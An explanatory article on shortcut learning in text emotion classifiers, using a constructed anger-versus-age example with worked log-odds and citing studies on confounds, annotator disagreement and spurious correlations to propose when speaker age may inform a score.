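# Shortcut learning in emotion classifiers: how to tell whether a model detects anger or the speaker's age

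## How a model trained to find anger can learn the speaker's age

An emotion classifier is a program that reads a piece of text and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels, such as "angry" or "calm". A company might use one to decide which customer messages staff should answer first. Developers usually train the classifier from examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect messages, ask people to label them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's weights so that its answers match the labels as often as possible.

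If most of the angry messages in the training data come from older people, a model can reach high agreement with the labels by detecting how older people write rather than anger. It will look like a good anger detector as long as new messages come from the same mixture of people, but it will misjudge calm older customers and angry younger ones. No published study appears to document exactly this failure in an anger classifier in everyday use. The evidence comes from related classifiers that picked up writing style, gender or the colour of an image, and from one study of mental illness in which the confusion did involve age.

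Researchers call the general problem shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. The paper grouped under this term several failures that had gone by separate names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but relied on the faces of the people who asked them. Psychologists called such cases unintended cue learning, and the paper retells one in which rats appeared to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

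### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a firm trains an anger classifier on 1,000 customer messages, half from speakers over 60 and half from speakers under 30. Annotators marked 450 of the older speakers' messages as angry, but only 50 of the younger speakers'.

| Speaker | Angry | Calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Under 30 | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Whether this imbalance reflects the firm's customers or the way it collected their messages makes no difference to the arithmetic.

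The *target* is what the classifier should detect, here anger. The *label* is the category an annotator assigned to a message. Label and target can differ, but in the constructed example every label is correct. Age is the *confound*, a variable linked in the data both to the words people use and to the label. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, Landeiro and Culotta (2016) give a similar case, a classifier that predicts the political affiliation of Twitter users. They warn that the classifier may put too much weight on age-related words if its developers don't account for age.

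A *proxy* is a feature that a model can use in place of the target because the two occur together in the data. In these 1,000 messages, an expression typical of people over 60 is a proxy for anger, although it doesn't express anger. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training data by using a proxy but fails on examples where only the proxy or only the target is present. Here the shortcut is "older means angry". Each of the four combinations of age and label is a *group*. The 50 older-calm and 50 younger-angry messages are the *conflicting examples*, because the shortcut misclassifies them.

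In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two things, but many machine-learning papers use the word for the misleading feature itself. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning. It also points out that whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. If the firm had asked for a classifier of age groups, the model should have relied on the expressions typical of people over 60 rather than the angry ones.

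### Why training prefers age

Suppose that each message contains two cues. One is a real anger cue, such as a threat to cancel or a sarcastic thank-you, which is right 85% of the time at every age. The other is the speaker's age, which we assume for now that the model can infer from the text without error. The rule "older means angry" is right on 450 messages from older speakers and 450 from younger speakers, or 90% of the total, compared with 85% for the anger cue alone. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) minimises the average error over the pooled data, so a model that could use only one cue would learn to use age.

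A real model can combine them. Assume that the cues are independent given the label: among angry messages, the anger cue is equally reliable whoever wrote them, and the same holds among calm ones. The evidence then adds up on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of anger divided by the probability of calm. Older speakers wrote 90% of the angry messages and 10% of the calm ones, so an older speaker multiplies the odds of anger by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the weight of age is ln 9 = 2.20. The anger cue multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, so its weight is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. Half of all the messages are angry, which means that neither label starts with an advantage, and the best combination is

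log-odds of anger = ±2.20 (age) ± 1.73 (anger cue),

with a plus for an older speaker or a present anger cue and a minus otherwise.

When the cues disagree, the combined model's prediction follows the speaker's age. It gives a calm-sounding message from an older speaker a 0.61 probability of anger, and an angry-sounding message from a younger speaker a 0.39 probability. If the firm flags everything above 0.5, the model gives the same yes-or-no answers as the crude rule "older means angry". The anger cue changes only the model's confidence, raising the score of an older speaker's message from 0.61 to 0.98.

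Dropping age would raise the training loss. Classifiers usually train on the log loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. In the constructed data, the average log loss is 0.42 with the anger cue alone, 0.33 with age alone and 0.22 with both. Dropping age therefore nearly doubles the loss, and the training procedure has no information that would justify accepting the increase.

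In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues worked through the same structure with other numbers. Their intended cue is right 75% of the time, while the misleading cue is right 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in another. The best predictor over both sets uses both cues but follows the misleading one whenever they disagree. When they reversed the misleading cue's link to the label, so that it was right only 10% of the time, the predictor was wrong in 90% of cases. Their calculation is a simplified version of an image experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), where the intended cue was the shape of a handwritten digit and the misleading cue was its colour, red or green. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way relied on the colour and failed when its link to the label was reversed.

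In the constructed example, the model learns age only because it is the less noisy cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists this among several causes. Another is that ordinary training tends to favour whatever is easier to learn. This would probably make an anger classifier even more likely to learn age, because signs of age can be single words scattered through a message, while anger often depends on how words combine, as in a sarcastic "wonderful service". A further cause is that very large models can memorise the exceptions. Such a model could store the 100 conflicting examples individually, reach 100% accuracy on its training data, and still apply the age rule to every new message.

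### Why held-out accuracy hides the shortcut

Developers normally check a classifier on held-out data, messages that they set aside at random before training. Random selection gives the held-out messages the same make-up as the training messages, including the same link between age and anger. The constructed model therefore reaches 90% on them. Its accuracy depends almost entirely on who wrote the test messages:

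| Test set | Older messages that are angry | Younger messages that are angry | Model that follows age | Anger cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, same make-up | 90% | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% | 85% |
| Conflicting examples only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 85% |

The model that follows age does no better than chance on the *balanced test set*, where anger is equally common at every age, and much worse than chance on the *reversed test set*. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where a model does worst, is 0%, because it gets every calm older message and every angry younger message wrong. A model that follows only the anger cue has a worst-group accuracy of 85%. But the model that follows age is five percentage points more accurate on held-out data, so a developer who compared the two there would choose it.

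Testing on more held-out data of the same kind would not show whether the model detects anger or age. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network could solve the task using shape, size (the moons were smaller) or position, so no test on similar pictures could reveal which it relied on. When they tested a standard network on pictures with the objects in new places, they found that it had learned position.

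Landeiro and Culotta expect a shortcut to do little harm to accuracy while the confound's influence stays the same from training to use, but they doubt that it will. Labelled datasets are often small, so the link between the confound and the label can differ by chance between the training data and later data, and in many domains it shifts over time. Their clearest example is a classifier that had to recognise a speaker's party from floor speeches in the Canadian parliament, where the confound was whether the party was in government. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so the link reversed completely. A firm that starts selling to students, or opens its complaints line to a new region, could change its mix of customers just as abruptly.

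Even if the model's accuracy stayed stable, its errors would still fall on particular groups of customers. In the constructed data, it misclassifies 100 of every 1,000 messages, all from calm older people and angry younger people.

### When the text reveals age only some of the time

No real model infers age from text without error. Suppose the style of a message suggests the right age group 80% of the time. Then 74% of angry messages are in the older group's style (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), compared with 26% of calm ones. The weight of age falls from 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, which is below the anger cue's 1.73, so the anger cue determines the answer whenever the two conflict. Accuracy is 85% on all the test sets in the table above, and the shortcut no longer affects the yes-or-no answers.

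It remains in the scores:

| Style of the message | Anger cue absent | Anger cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Younger | 0.06 | 0.67 |

A calm message in an older style scores more than five times as high as one in a younger style. Whether this does harm depends on how the firm uses the scores. If it ranks its queue by score, calm older-style messages will come before calm younger-style ones. If it lowers the threshold to 0.3 to miss fewer angry customers, it will flag every message in an older style, angry or not. With a threshold of 0.7, it will miss all anger in a younger style.

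Kamath and colleagues also found that a misleading cue still affected the model's outputs when the intended cue was more reliable. The intended cue was right 90% of the time, compared with 80% and 75% for the misleading cue. Ordinary training gave the correct yes-or-no rule, but inputs with the same intended cue scored 0.94 or 0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on the misleading cue. When they reversed the misleading cue's link to the label, the model's average squared-error loss rose from about 0.15 to 0.28, while the loss of a predictor that ignored that cue stayed at 0.18.

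For age to outweigh an anger cue that is right 85% of the time, the text would have to reveal the age group in about 94% of messages (solving 0.1 + 0.8r = 0.85 for r).

### How words reveal age without naming it

In *Detecting Age-Related Linguistic Patterns in Dialogue*, Jansen, Sinclair and colleagues (2022) tested whether a classifier could identify a speaker's age group from a single transcribed utterance. They used the spoken part of the British National Corpus, which consists of informal talk recorded between 2012 and 2016, and kept only conversations between two people in the same age group. They split these into utterances averaging under 12 words and sampled about 67,000. Half came from speakers aged 19–29 and half from speakers aged 50 and over, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

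A simple model that used only individual words reached 70.1%. Adding two- and three-word sequences raised this to 72.2%, and BERT, a neural language model from 2018, reached 72.9% after further training on the task. The small gap suggests that most of the usable signal is in individual words and short phrases. Typical signs of a younger speaker were "um", "cool", "was like", "wanna" and "uni", while "yes", "wonderful", "you know" and "shed" pointed to an older one, although none of these refers to age.

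Two features of the study pull in different directions. Short utterances carried little signal: those that both of the best models got wrong averaged about 6 words, against 13.5 for those that both got right. A customer's message of several sentences may well give away more. On the other hand, Jansen and colleagues split the utterances at random and do not mention keeping each speaker's utterances together. The models may have met the same people, and the same topics of conversation, in training and in testing, which would flatter the accuracy. ("Shed" may belong to a few conversations about sheds.)

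The problem in the constructed example remains even at 73%. The weight of age would be 0.77, and calm-sounding messages would score 0.28 in an older style and 0.08 in a younger one. The word lists also give reason to doubt that the cues are independent. Swear words were among the strongest signs of a younger speaker, and they are also an obvious sign of anger. Young speakers in the firm's training data are mostly calm, so a swear word would raise the score through its meaning and lower it through its link with youth. A model might therefore underrate the anger in messages where young customers swear at the firm.

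Deleting the age field from the customer records does not stop a model from learning the speaker's age. Geirhos and colleagues cite a similar problem with gender in a recruitment tool developed by Amazon. Removing applicants' names would not have hidden their gender, because the model could infer it from other details, such as the names of all-women colleges.

Although a classifier can read age from text, an emotion classifier may not use it. The closest experimental evidence concerns writing style. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) took online comments with four emotion labels (neutral, amusement, joy and excitement) and had a language model rewrite them in a formal or casual register. They made all the excitement comments formal and all the neutral ones casual, with intermediate proportions for the other two labels. BERT scored 89.1% on test comments with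 the same link between style and emotion, and 30.2% when the link was reversed. Three Llama models from 2023 and 2024 also did worse on the reversed comments. For excitement and neutral comments, the link was stronger than the 90% in the constructed example, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may have changed the correct label of some comments. The Llama models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the size of the drop may differ in newer systems. The experiment does show that a classifier can learn a shortcut from style spread across a whole message, without any single telltale word.

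Age was the confound in a study of Twitter users who had disclosed a diagnosis of depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In *The Role of Personality, Age and Gender in Tweeting about Mental Illnesses* (2015), Preoţiuc-Pietro, Eichstaedt and colleagues estimated each user's age from the wording of the tweets, using a model trained on Facebook posts. They then tested how well classifiers could distinguish the 370 users with PTSD from the 483 with depression. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Estimated age alone gave an AUC of 0.801, almost as high as the 0.812 from a classifier that used 12,677 words and phrases.

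The near-equal scores suggest that the larger classifier used little information besides age, though they do not prove that it relied on age. Few differences in language between the two diagnoses remained once the researchers controlled for age. They warned that a real application would probably overpredict PTSD in older users. In distinguishing users with PTSD from ordinary users, however, a classifier scored 0.742 using estimated age and 0.917 using words and phrases, so the wording there held a good deal of information beyond age.

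### The speaker, the words and the person described

In discussions of text classifiers, "age" can mean three things: the age of the speaker, which is the confound in the constructed example; the presence of words about age, such as "pensioner", "old" or "teenager"; or the age of the person a message describes. These often coincide but can differ. A 24-year-old who writes "my grandmother is 81 and your engineer kept her waiting all afternoon" is young, but the person described is old and the message contains words about age. A 70-year-old man who writes "yes, right, the parcel came, wonderful" is old, but his message contains no words about age.

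Confusing words about age with the speaker's age leads to the wrong test. Some sentiment tools score sentences containing "old" and "young" differently, but that doesn't show how they treat older writers. A firm could also delete "pensioner" and "retired" from every message without changing the speaker's style. Words about age may still become a second proxy for the speaker's age if older customers mention their pensions and grandchildren more often than younger ones do. The model would then score a 24-year-old's complaint about a pension as though an older person had written it.

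The model's input includes the speaker's style but not their age, so which calm messages get the higher score depends on style. In the constructed example with 80% legibility, one older speaker in five writes in a younger style and avoids the higher score, while one younger speaker in five writes in an older style and gets it. Across all messages that are actually calm, the average score is 0.37 for older speakers and 0.20 for younger speakers. That gap is smaller than the one between the two styles, so a firm that compares average scores by its customers' recorded ages will underestimate how strongly its model responds to style.

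## Settling what the anger label measures and when age may count

Tests can show that a model's score follows the speaker's age. Whether that is a fault depends on what the firm wants to detect and how it will use the score, so the firm has to settle both before testing. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate the difficulty with a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient, because the token's position differed from hospital to hospital. One can object that the token has nothing to do with pneumonia, that the model would fail on scans from other hospitals, that no doctor would diagnose pneumonia that way, or that the model's errors could harm patients.

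Bell and Wang found all four objections in machine-learning papers on misleading correlations, but very few of those papers relied on a formal causal definition. The objections all lead to the same verdict on the token, but they may lead to different verdicts on age. A complaint handler might sensibly consider a customer's age, and the link between age and anger might stay stable for years, yet the firm might still think it unfair to let age affect who gets an answer first.

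### Anger felt, expressed and perceived

An anger label can record what the writer felt, what the writer put into the message, or what a reader found in it. In a constructed example, a 68-year-old customer writes: "Thank you for your reply. Your office has now promised me a Tuesday visit three times. I should be grateful for a telephone call." She was furious but chose to show only mild irritation. Five annotators rate the message's anger from 0 (none) to 3 (high). Three give it 0 and two give it 1.

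| What the label measures | Whom the firm asks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anger felt | The customer, about her mood as she wrote | High (3) |
| Anger expressed | The customer, about what she meant to convey | Low (1) |
| Anger perceived | The annotators | None |

The scale and the rule for the last row come from *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), an emotion-detection benchmark whose labels explicitly record perceived emotion. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators mark it and the average rating exceeds 0.5. Two annotators noticed some anger in this message, but the average is 0.4. If one of them had given it a 2 instead of a 1, the average would have been 0.6, and the correct answer would have changed for the same customer and message.

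The three kinds of anger also sometimes differ in real data. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts, each combining text and an image, from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. The participants reported both the emotion they had felt about an event and the emotion they had expressed when posting about it. In 13% of the posts that mainly expressed anger, the event had mainly aroused another emotion. Participants often left out negative emotions they had felt, but they rarely expressed ones they had not felt.

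Three readers per post then tried to work out what emotion the writer had expressed in 1,440 of the posts. Bagdon and colleagues scored the readers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of angry posts that a reader found with the share of posts the reader called angry that really were. Individual readers scored 0.44 for anger, and a majority vote of three scored 0.47. Readers matched each other better (0.52) than they matched the writers, so agreement among annotators is weak evidence that they have understood the writer. Readers did better when they knew what had happened. They scored 0.56 for anger in the quarter of posts where their description of the event was closest to the writer's, and 0.36 in the quarter where it was furthest away. A firm's annotators would probably do better if they could see the customer's earlier messages.

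*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found a similar gap in customer-service chats. Researchers at Ghent University asked 179 people to play customers in written conversations with what they thought was a chatbot, though a student was typing the replies. Participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from one conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same messages. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.61 among the outsiders but averaged only 0.21 between an outsider and a participant. Participants and outsiders agreed on 23% of the messages that either side called angry. For annoyance the overlap was 15%, and participants' "annoyance" label overlapped almost as much with the outsiders' "neutral" (12%).

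The participants acted out invented complaints and, unlike the outsiders, had no training in the labels, so some of the disagreement may come from the set-up. More than 83% were between 18 and 26, so the experiment can't show whether outsiders misread older customers more often than younger ones.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address that question more directly in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*. They gathered 729 posts from 123 American social media users aged 18 to 59, who labelled their own emotions. Three annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race then labelled each post, as did three who differed in at least two of these. Averaged over 28 categories, F1 against the writers' own labels was 0.32 for the similar annotators and 0.28 for the others, a small but statistically significant difference. The study had too few people in each group to separate the effect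 of age from those of gender and race, and it recruited nobody over 59.

The kind of anger the firm should measure depends on how it will use the score. It needs to know what customers feel to find those who are about to leave, and what their messages express to shield its staff from abuse. Perceived anger is enough if the firm only wants to reproduce the decisions of an experienced complaints team. In the constructed example, the target is expressed anger and the annotators' labels are assumed to be correct. A real firm would have to check the labels by asking a sample of customers what they meant and comparing their answers with the labels, separately for older and younger customers. Annotators who mistook older customers' politeness for calm, or their formality for coldness, could create a link between age and anger in the labels that the customers' answers would not show.

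### A test against writers' own mood tags

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested emotion classifiers against the writers' own labels, with gender rather than age as the group variable. The labels were mood tags that TalkLife, a platform where people share how they feel, asks users to attach to each post. The researchers obtained 6,633,562 posts written between 2011 and 2019 and selected 16 of the 64 tags, including four for anger: "Angry", "Annoyed", "Frustrated" and "Furious". After dropping posts of unsuitable length and users who did not give their gender as male or female, they had 1,711,514 posts from 146,883 users.

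The researchers registered their hypotheses and significance thresholds in advance. Earlier research supported predictions in both directions. Machine-learning systems often do worse on data from women, but women also tend to express emotion more openly, which might make their posts easier to classify. The comparison covered three dictionary methods, which score a text by looking up its words in a list, five trained classifiers, and nine language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The language models were not part of the registered plan, so the researchers treated those results as exploratory.

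Because the systems used different labels, Smirnov and colleagues reduced every output to positive, negative or neutral. They counted a *valence error* when a system labeled a negative post positive or vice versa, and a *salience error* when it labeled an emotional post neutral. Valence errors were significantly more common on men's posts in all 18 registered comparisons of positive and negative posts, in 43 of 45 comparisons by emotion, and in 115 of 144 by individual tag. None went significantly the other way. All nine language models also made more errors on men's posts.

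To judge whether the gap matters in practice, the researchers calculated how large a difference in emotion it could create where none exists. If a system misses a share e of women's emotional posts and e + Δ of men's, and both groups are equally emotional, it will appear to find more emotion among women by a factor of

(1 − e) / (1 − (e + Δ)) − 1.

For example, a system that misses 20% of women's angry posts and 24% of men's would detect 5.3% more anger among women (0.80/0.76 − 1). The average for the "Angry" tag across all the systems was also 5.3%. The figures for "Annoyed" and "Frustrated" were slightly lower, at about 4%, but the figure for "Furious" was 16.6%, the second highest of the 16 tags.

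Annotators may be one source of the gap. Smirnov and colleagues examined 1,001 short descriptions of times when the writer had felt a particular emotion. The researchers removed the word for the emotion, and five annotators per description tried to name it. The annotators were wrong 27.8% of the time for male writers and 23.6% for female writers. Majority voting lowered these rates to 23.4% and 18.2% but left a gap. Developers who trained and tested a classifier on such labels would not notice that it shared the annotators' errors.

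None of the systems received the writer's gender as an input, so an anger classifier without an age field could likewise miss more anger in one age group. But Smirnov and colleagues did not test age, so their results don't show which age group that would be. The results also don't show that the systems used gender as a shortcut. Men's posts may contain fewer signs of emotion, and a system could then make more errors on them without using any proxy for gender.

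The study also couldn't measure the error that matters most in the constructed example, finding anger in calm messages from older people, because none of its 16 tags stood for a calm mood. The researchers compared only whether labels were positive, negative or neutral, so a system that mistook anger for sadness counted as correct.

### Whether older and younger people differ in anger

If older and younger customers differ in how often they are angry, a dataset that reflects the difference isn't badly sampled. Psychologists have often found such a difference, but in the opposite direction to the one in the constructed data. The review *Emotional aging* describes several studies in which older adults reported less anger than younger ones during conflicts with other people, after watching an old woman talk about problems in a nursing home, and after listening to a recording of two people disparaging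 a third. Their sadness was at least as strong as younger adults', so age did not weaken every negative emotion. *Age Differences in Discrete Emotional States During Risk Taking* (Young and Mikels, 2020) likewise reports more anger among younger adults during a 40-round risk-taking task.

The evidence from everyday life is less clear. In *Emotional experience in the mornings and the evenings* (English and Carstensen, 2014), 135 people aged 22 to 93 recorded their emotions twice a day for 10 days. The older participants reported a more positive emotional life overall. However, according to the overview *Emotion and aging*, the only negative emotions they reported less were low-arousal ones, which involve little agitation. Psychologists usually class anger as a high-arousal emotion, so the diaries do not support a general decline in everyday anger with age. The diaries are probably a better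 guide than reactions to film clips for a firm that receives messages about ordinary annoyances.

All these studies measured felt anger. There is less evidence on how people of different ages express anger, and it concerns faces rather than text. *Facial age affects emotional expression decoding* describes research in which people relived episodes that had made them angry or sad. Older adults knitted their brows more, while younger adults showed contempt, shame and joy for longer, with no matching difference in what they felt. These habits may reflect people's generation rather than their age. If the same is true of written anger, a firm could not assume that people who turn 60 in 2040 will write complaints the way people over 60 do now.

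A difference in expression can also reflect a real difference in feeling. *The Rocky Road from Experience to Expression of Emotions* reports an experiment in which women and men wrote replies to a sexist blog post. Women's replies contained more anger, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how angry the participants felt. A developer who forced an anger classifier to give both groups the same average score would have hidden the fact that the women felt angrier.

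Even a real age difference would rarely justify the constructed model's weight on age. Suppose the firm found that 15% of messages from older customers and 20% of those from younger customers are angry. Before anyone reads the message, the log-odds of anger would be ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73 for an older customer and ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 for a younger one, which is 0.35 higher. The constructed model's age weight of ±2.20 instead makes the log-odds 4.39 higher for the older speaker, so both the size and the direction of the weight would be wrong.

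### When a correlation is spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if it arises by chance or because a third variable affects both. Bell and Wang point out that such a correlation can still be useful. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. A model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the night, and the correlation would last, even though brighter nights don't cause larger tides. Age and anger could likewise have a lasting correlation that helps a model predict anger, even if neither causes the other.

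The machine-learning survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) instead defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. In the constructed data, age predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, so the definition helps only someone who already knows that this link won't hold in other data.

Gardner and colleagues (2021) took a stricter position, which *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines in detail. They argued that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. "Furious" usually points to anger, but it doesn't in "I was never furious with your staff", and a model that relies on the word alone will do badly wherever such sentences are common. By this standard, "furious" is as suspect as "shed", one of the words that Jansen and colleagues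 found typical of speakers over 50.

Eisenstein replies that the two kinds of word differ in an important way. A feature is *informative* if knowing it changes the probability of the label. The label is *invariant* to a feature if changing that feature, and nothing else, would leave the label as it was. He demonstrates the difference with a toy model of restaurant reviews, in which every sentence has three parts, such as "the pizza", "was" and "delicious". Sentiment depends only on the last two parts. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly the food and the sentiment occur together:

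| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

With α = 0.8, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05, the same proportions as in the constructed data, where pizza corresponds to an older speaker and positive sentiment to anger. "Pizza" is then highly informative, since 90% of sentences about pizza are positive. Yet the sentiment is invariant to it, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never turns praise into criticism. Eisenstein wants to remove such correlations. This one could plausibly reverse, since α would be negative if the reviewers preferred sushi. Reviewers are much less likely to use "delicious" as criticism.

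The toy model also shows that a word can matter without being informative. Suppose half of the positive reviews say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative reviews say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the word alone doesn't predict the sentiment. But replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment of any sentence that contains it. A developer who deleted every informative word from an anger classifier's vocabulary would lose "furious" and might still keep some words that determine the answer.

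Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify a spurious correlation without knowledge of the subject. The firm can count messages to see whether age and anger occur together, but to judge whether the link is spurious, it needs a view of what causes the label. That depends on which kind of anger it has chosen to measure. Rewriting an older customer's message in a younger voice, while keeping the anger the same, would not change the correct label for expressed anger. The same rewrite could change the correct label for perceived anger, because annotators might react to the voice itself. Felt anger comes before the message, and the writer's age might influence both the feeling and the wording. Eisenstein notes that it is often unclear whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. His toy model covers only the case where the text comes first.

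### Where knowing the speaker's age helps

Invariance to age would be too strict a requirement if people of different ages used the same words to mean different things. In *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, Hovy (2015) tested whether information about a text's author improves sentiment classification. He used Trustpilot reviews from Denmark, France, Germany, the UK and the US, written by people under 35 or over 45, and treated one star as negative, three as neutral and five as positive. For each age group, he trained a separate classifier and separate word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the contexts they occur in. He compared these with a system trained on a mixture of both groups.

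Separate classifiers for each age group averaged an F1 of 56.44 out of 100, compared with 55.89 for the mixed system. Results improved in four of the five countries, but only the British gain, from 59.72 to 60.83, was statistically significant. Separating reviewers by gender raised the average from 61.92 to 62.16.

Hovy attributes these tiny gains to differences in how the age groups use language. In the original data, people over 45 gave more positive ratings than people under 35, but he balanced the three sentiment labels so that a classifier could not use this difference. His classifiers therefore used age differently from the constructed model, which treats an anger cue the same way at every age and raises every older speaker's score.

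Swear words show how the two uses of age differ. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that younger customers swear in 40% of their angry messages and 20% of their calm ones, while older customers swear in 20% of their angry messages and 2% of their calm ones. A swear word would then double the odds of anger for a younger customer and multiply them by 10 for an older one, even if both groups were angry equally often. A model that learned this pattern would use age to interpret the swear word, without treating age itself as evidence of anger.

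Hovy's methods are more than a decade old, and newer systems may gain less from demographic information. Li and colleagues gave five language models from 2023 and 2024 the age, gender and race of each post's author. The change in F1 was statistically significant, but the median was 0.40 both with and without the information. The models may have already inferred much of it from the posts, or they may have been unable to use it. Either way, a firm would probably lose little accuracy by leaving out the customer's age.

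### A rule for using age

The firm can adopt the rule that **age may inform the score only if its link with the target will hold where the firm uses the model and considering age is permissible for that use.** The rule applies whether the model uses age to raise a whole group's score or to interpret particular words.

To meet the first condition, the firm should check that the correlation in its training data also holds in messages from other periods, products and channels, using labels that record the kind of anger it has chosen. It should also have some explanation of why the correlation will last. General findings about ageing are not enough, since people who write to a complaints desk are not a random sample of their age group. If the firm expects its customers to change, or can't tell whether the correlation will last, it should leave age out.

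The second condition depends on how the score will be used. To estimate how many angry messages will arrive next month, a firm with a stable customer base might reasonably use the rates for each age group, because the estimate doesn't single anyone out. If the firm wants to know which age group is angrier, it can't let age itself raise or lower the scores, because the answer would then partly repeat an age difference built into the model. Using age to rank individual customers is harder to justify, because a calm customer would move up or down the queue because of how other people their age behave. Company policy or the law may forbid that even where the link between age and anger is stable.

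The rule can also justify keeping age. Where both conditions hold, removing age would discard useful information, and correcting a model for the wrong variable can itself cause harm.

In the constructed example, the firm wants to detect expressed anger and ranks individual customers by their scores. It also plans to sell to students and has no evidence that its 90% link will still hold when it does. Age meets neither condition, so two messages that express the same anger should receive the same score whether the writer is 25 or 70.

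## Checking the training data for a link between age and anger

Training will favour age only if age helps to predict the label, and the firm can find that out before it trains anything. It needs the age of each speaker, the label of each message and a table with four cells. (A language model that the firm adapts to its task may already associate old age with anger from its earlier training. A check of the firm's own data would miss that.)

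### Three ways the link can arise

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built misleading links into datasets of book reviews, news articles and film plots, using three mechanisms on each, then reversed the links in the test data. In all nine cases, a classifier trained in the ordinary way did worse on the reversed data than one trained to ignore unstable links. A shortcut can therefore do harm whatever its origin, but the origin still matters to the firm because it affects how long the link will last and how to remove it.

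Age can be a common cause of how people write and of how angry their messages are. Suppose older customers write 450 of the 500 messages to the firm's complaints line and 50 of the 500 messages to its general chat. In the extreme case where every complaint is angry and every chat message is calm, the result is exactly the constructed table, although age makes no difference to anger within either channel. The firm can check for this by making a separate table for each channel, product and period. Such a link lasts only as long as the customers' habits, and it could disappear in a week if the firm closed the complaints line and sent everyone to the chat.

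The way a firm selects its data can create a link between age and anger even when the two are unrelated among its customers. Suppose the firm receives 2,000 messages, 500 in each of the four groups. It scans paper letters, which come mostly from older people, only when they lead to a dispute. Its chat system, which younger people prefer, deletes a conversation once staff hand an angry customer over to the telephone team. If 90% of the older-angry and younger-calm messages are kept, but only 10% of the others, the training data again contain 450 older-angry, 50 older-calm, 50 younger-angry and 450 younger-calm messages. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that selection changes only how often the underlying values occur together, not the values themselves. Comparing the kept messages with a sample of the discarded ones would reveal the problem, if any discarded ones still exist. A firm can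 also create the link by adding data, such as several hundred calm messages from a student forum.

Labelling can also create the link if annotators read an older speaker's style as angry. The closest evidence is about gender and faces. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) reports that annotators labelled men's and women's expressions differently even when the facial movements were the same. A model trained on those labels reproduced the bias when it labelled 540,000 further images. The bias was much smaller in laboratory images, perhaps because experts had vetted them.

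Annotator bias alone would probably not produce a link as strong as the one in the constructed example. If half of each age group's messages were really angry, annotators would have to label 200 of the 250 calm messages from older customers as angry and miss the anger in 200 of the 250 angry messages from younger customers. A weaker bias could still add to a link from another source, which is another reason to compare the labels with what customers say they meant. The constructed example assumes correct labels, so its link must come from the customers or from how the messages were selected.

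In the third mechanism Grunenwald and colleagues describe, the link between age and anger comes from how angry people write rather than from annotator bias. A furious customer may write "I have been with you for forty years", where a calm one would not mention it. Angry messages would then contain more words about age, even if older and younger customers were angry equally often.

### Missing age groups and missing records

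To check for a link, the firm needs messages from people of different ages and a record of how old they are. Published emotion datasets often lack both. *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases* (Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2021) reviewed 130 collections of emotional speech, images and video. Only 49 gave the age range of the people recorded, although 94 gave figures for gender. Nine gave the age range of the annotators. People in their twenties and thirties appeared in the most datasets, and children and people over 65 in the fewest. Where the creators gave an age range, its upper limit averaged about 45. The review probably overstates how well the datasets cover each age group, because it counted a group as present if the stated range overlapped it at all. A dataset with a single 66-year-old would count as including people over 65.

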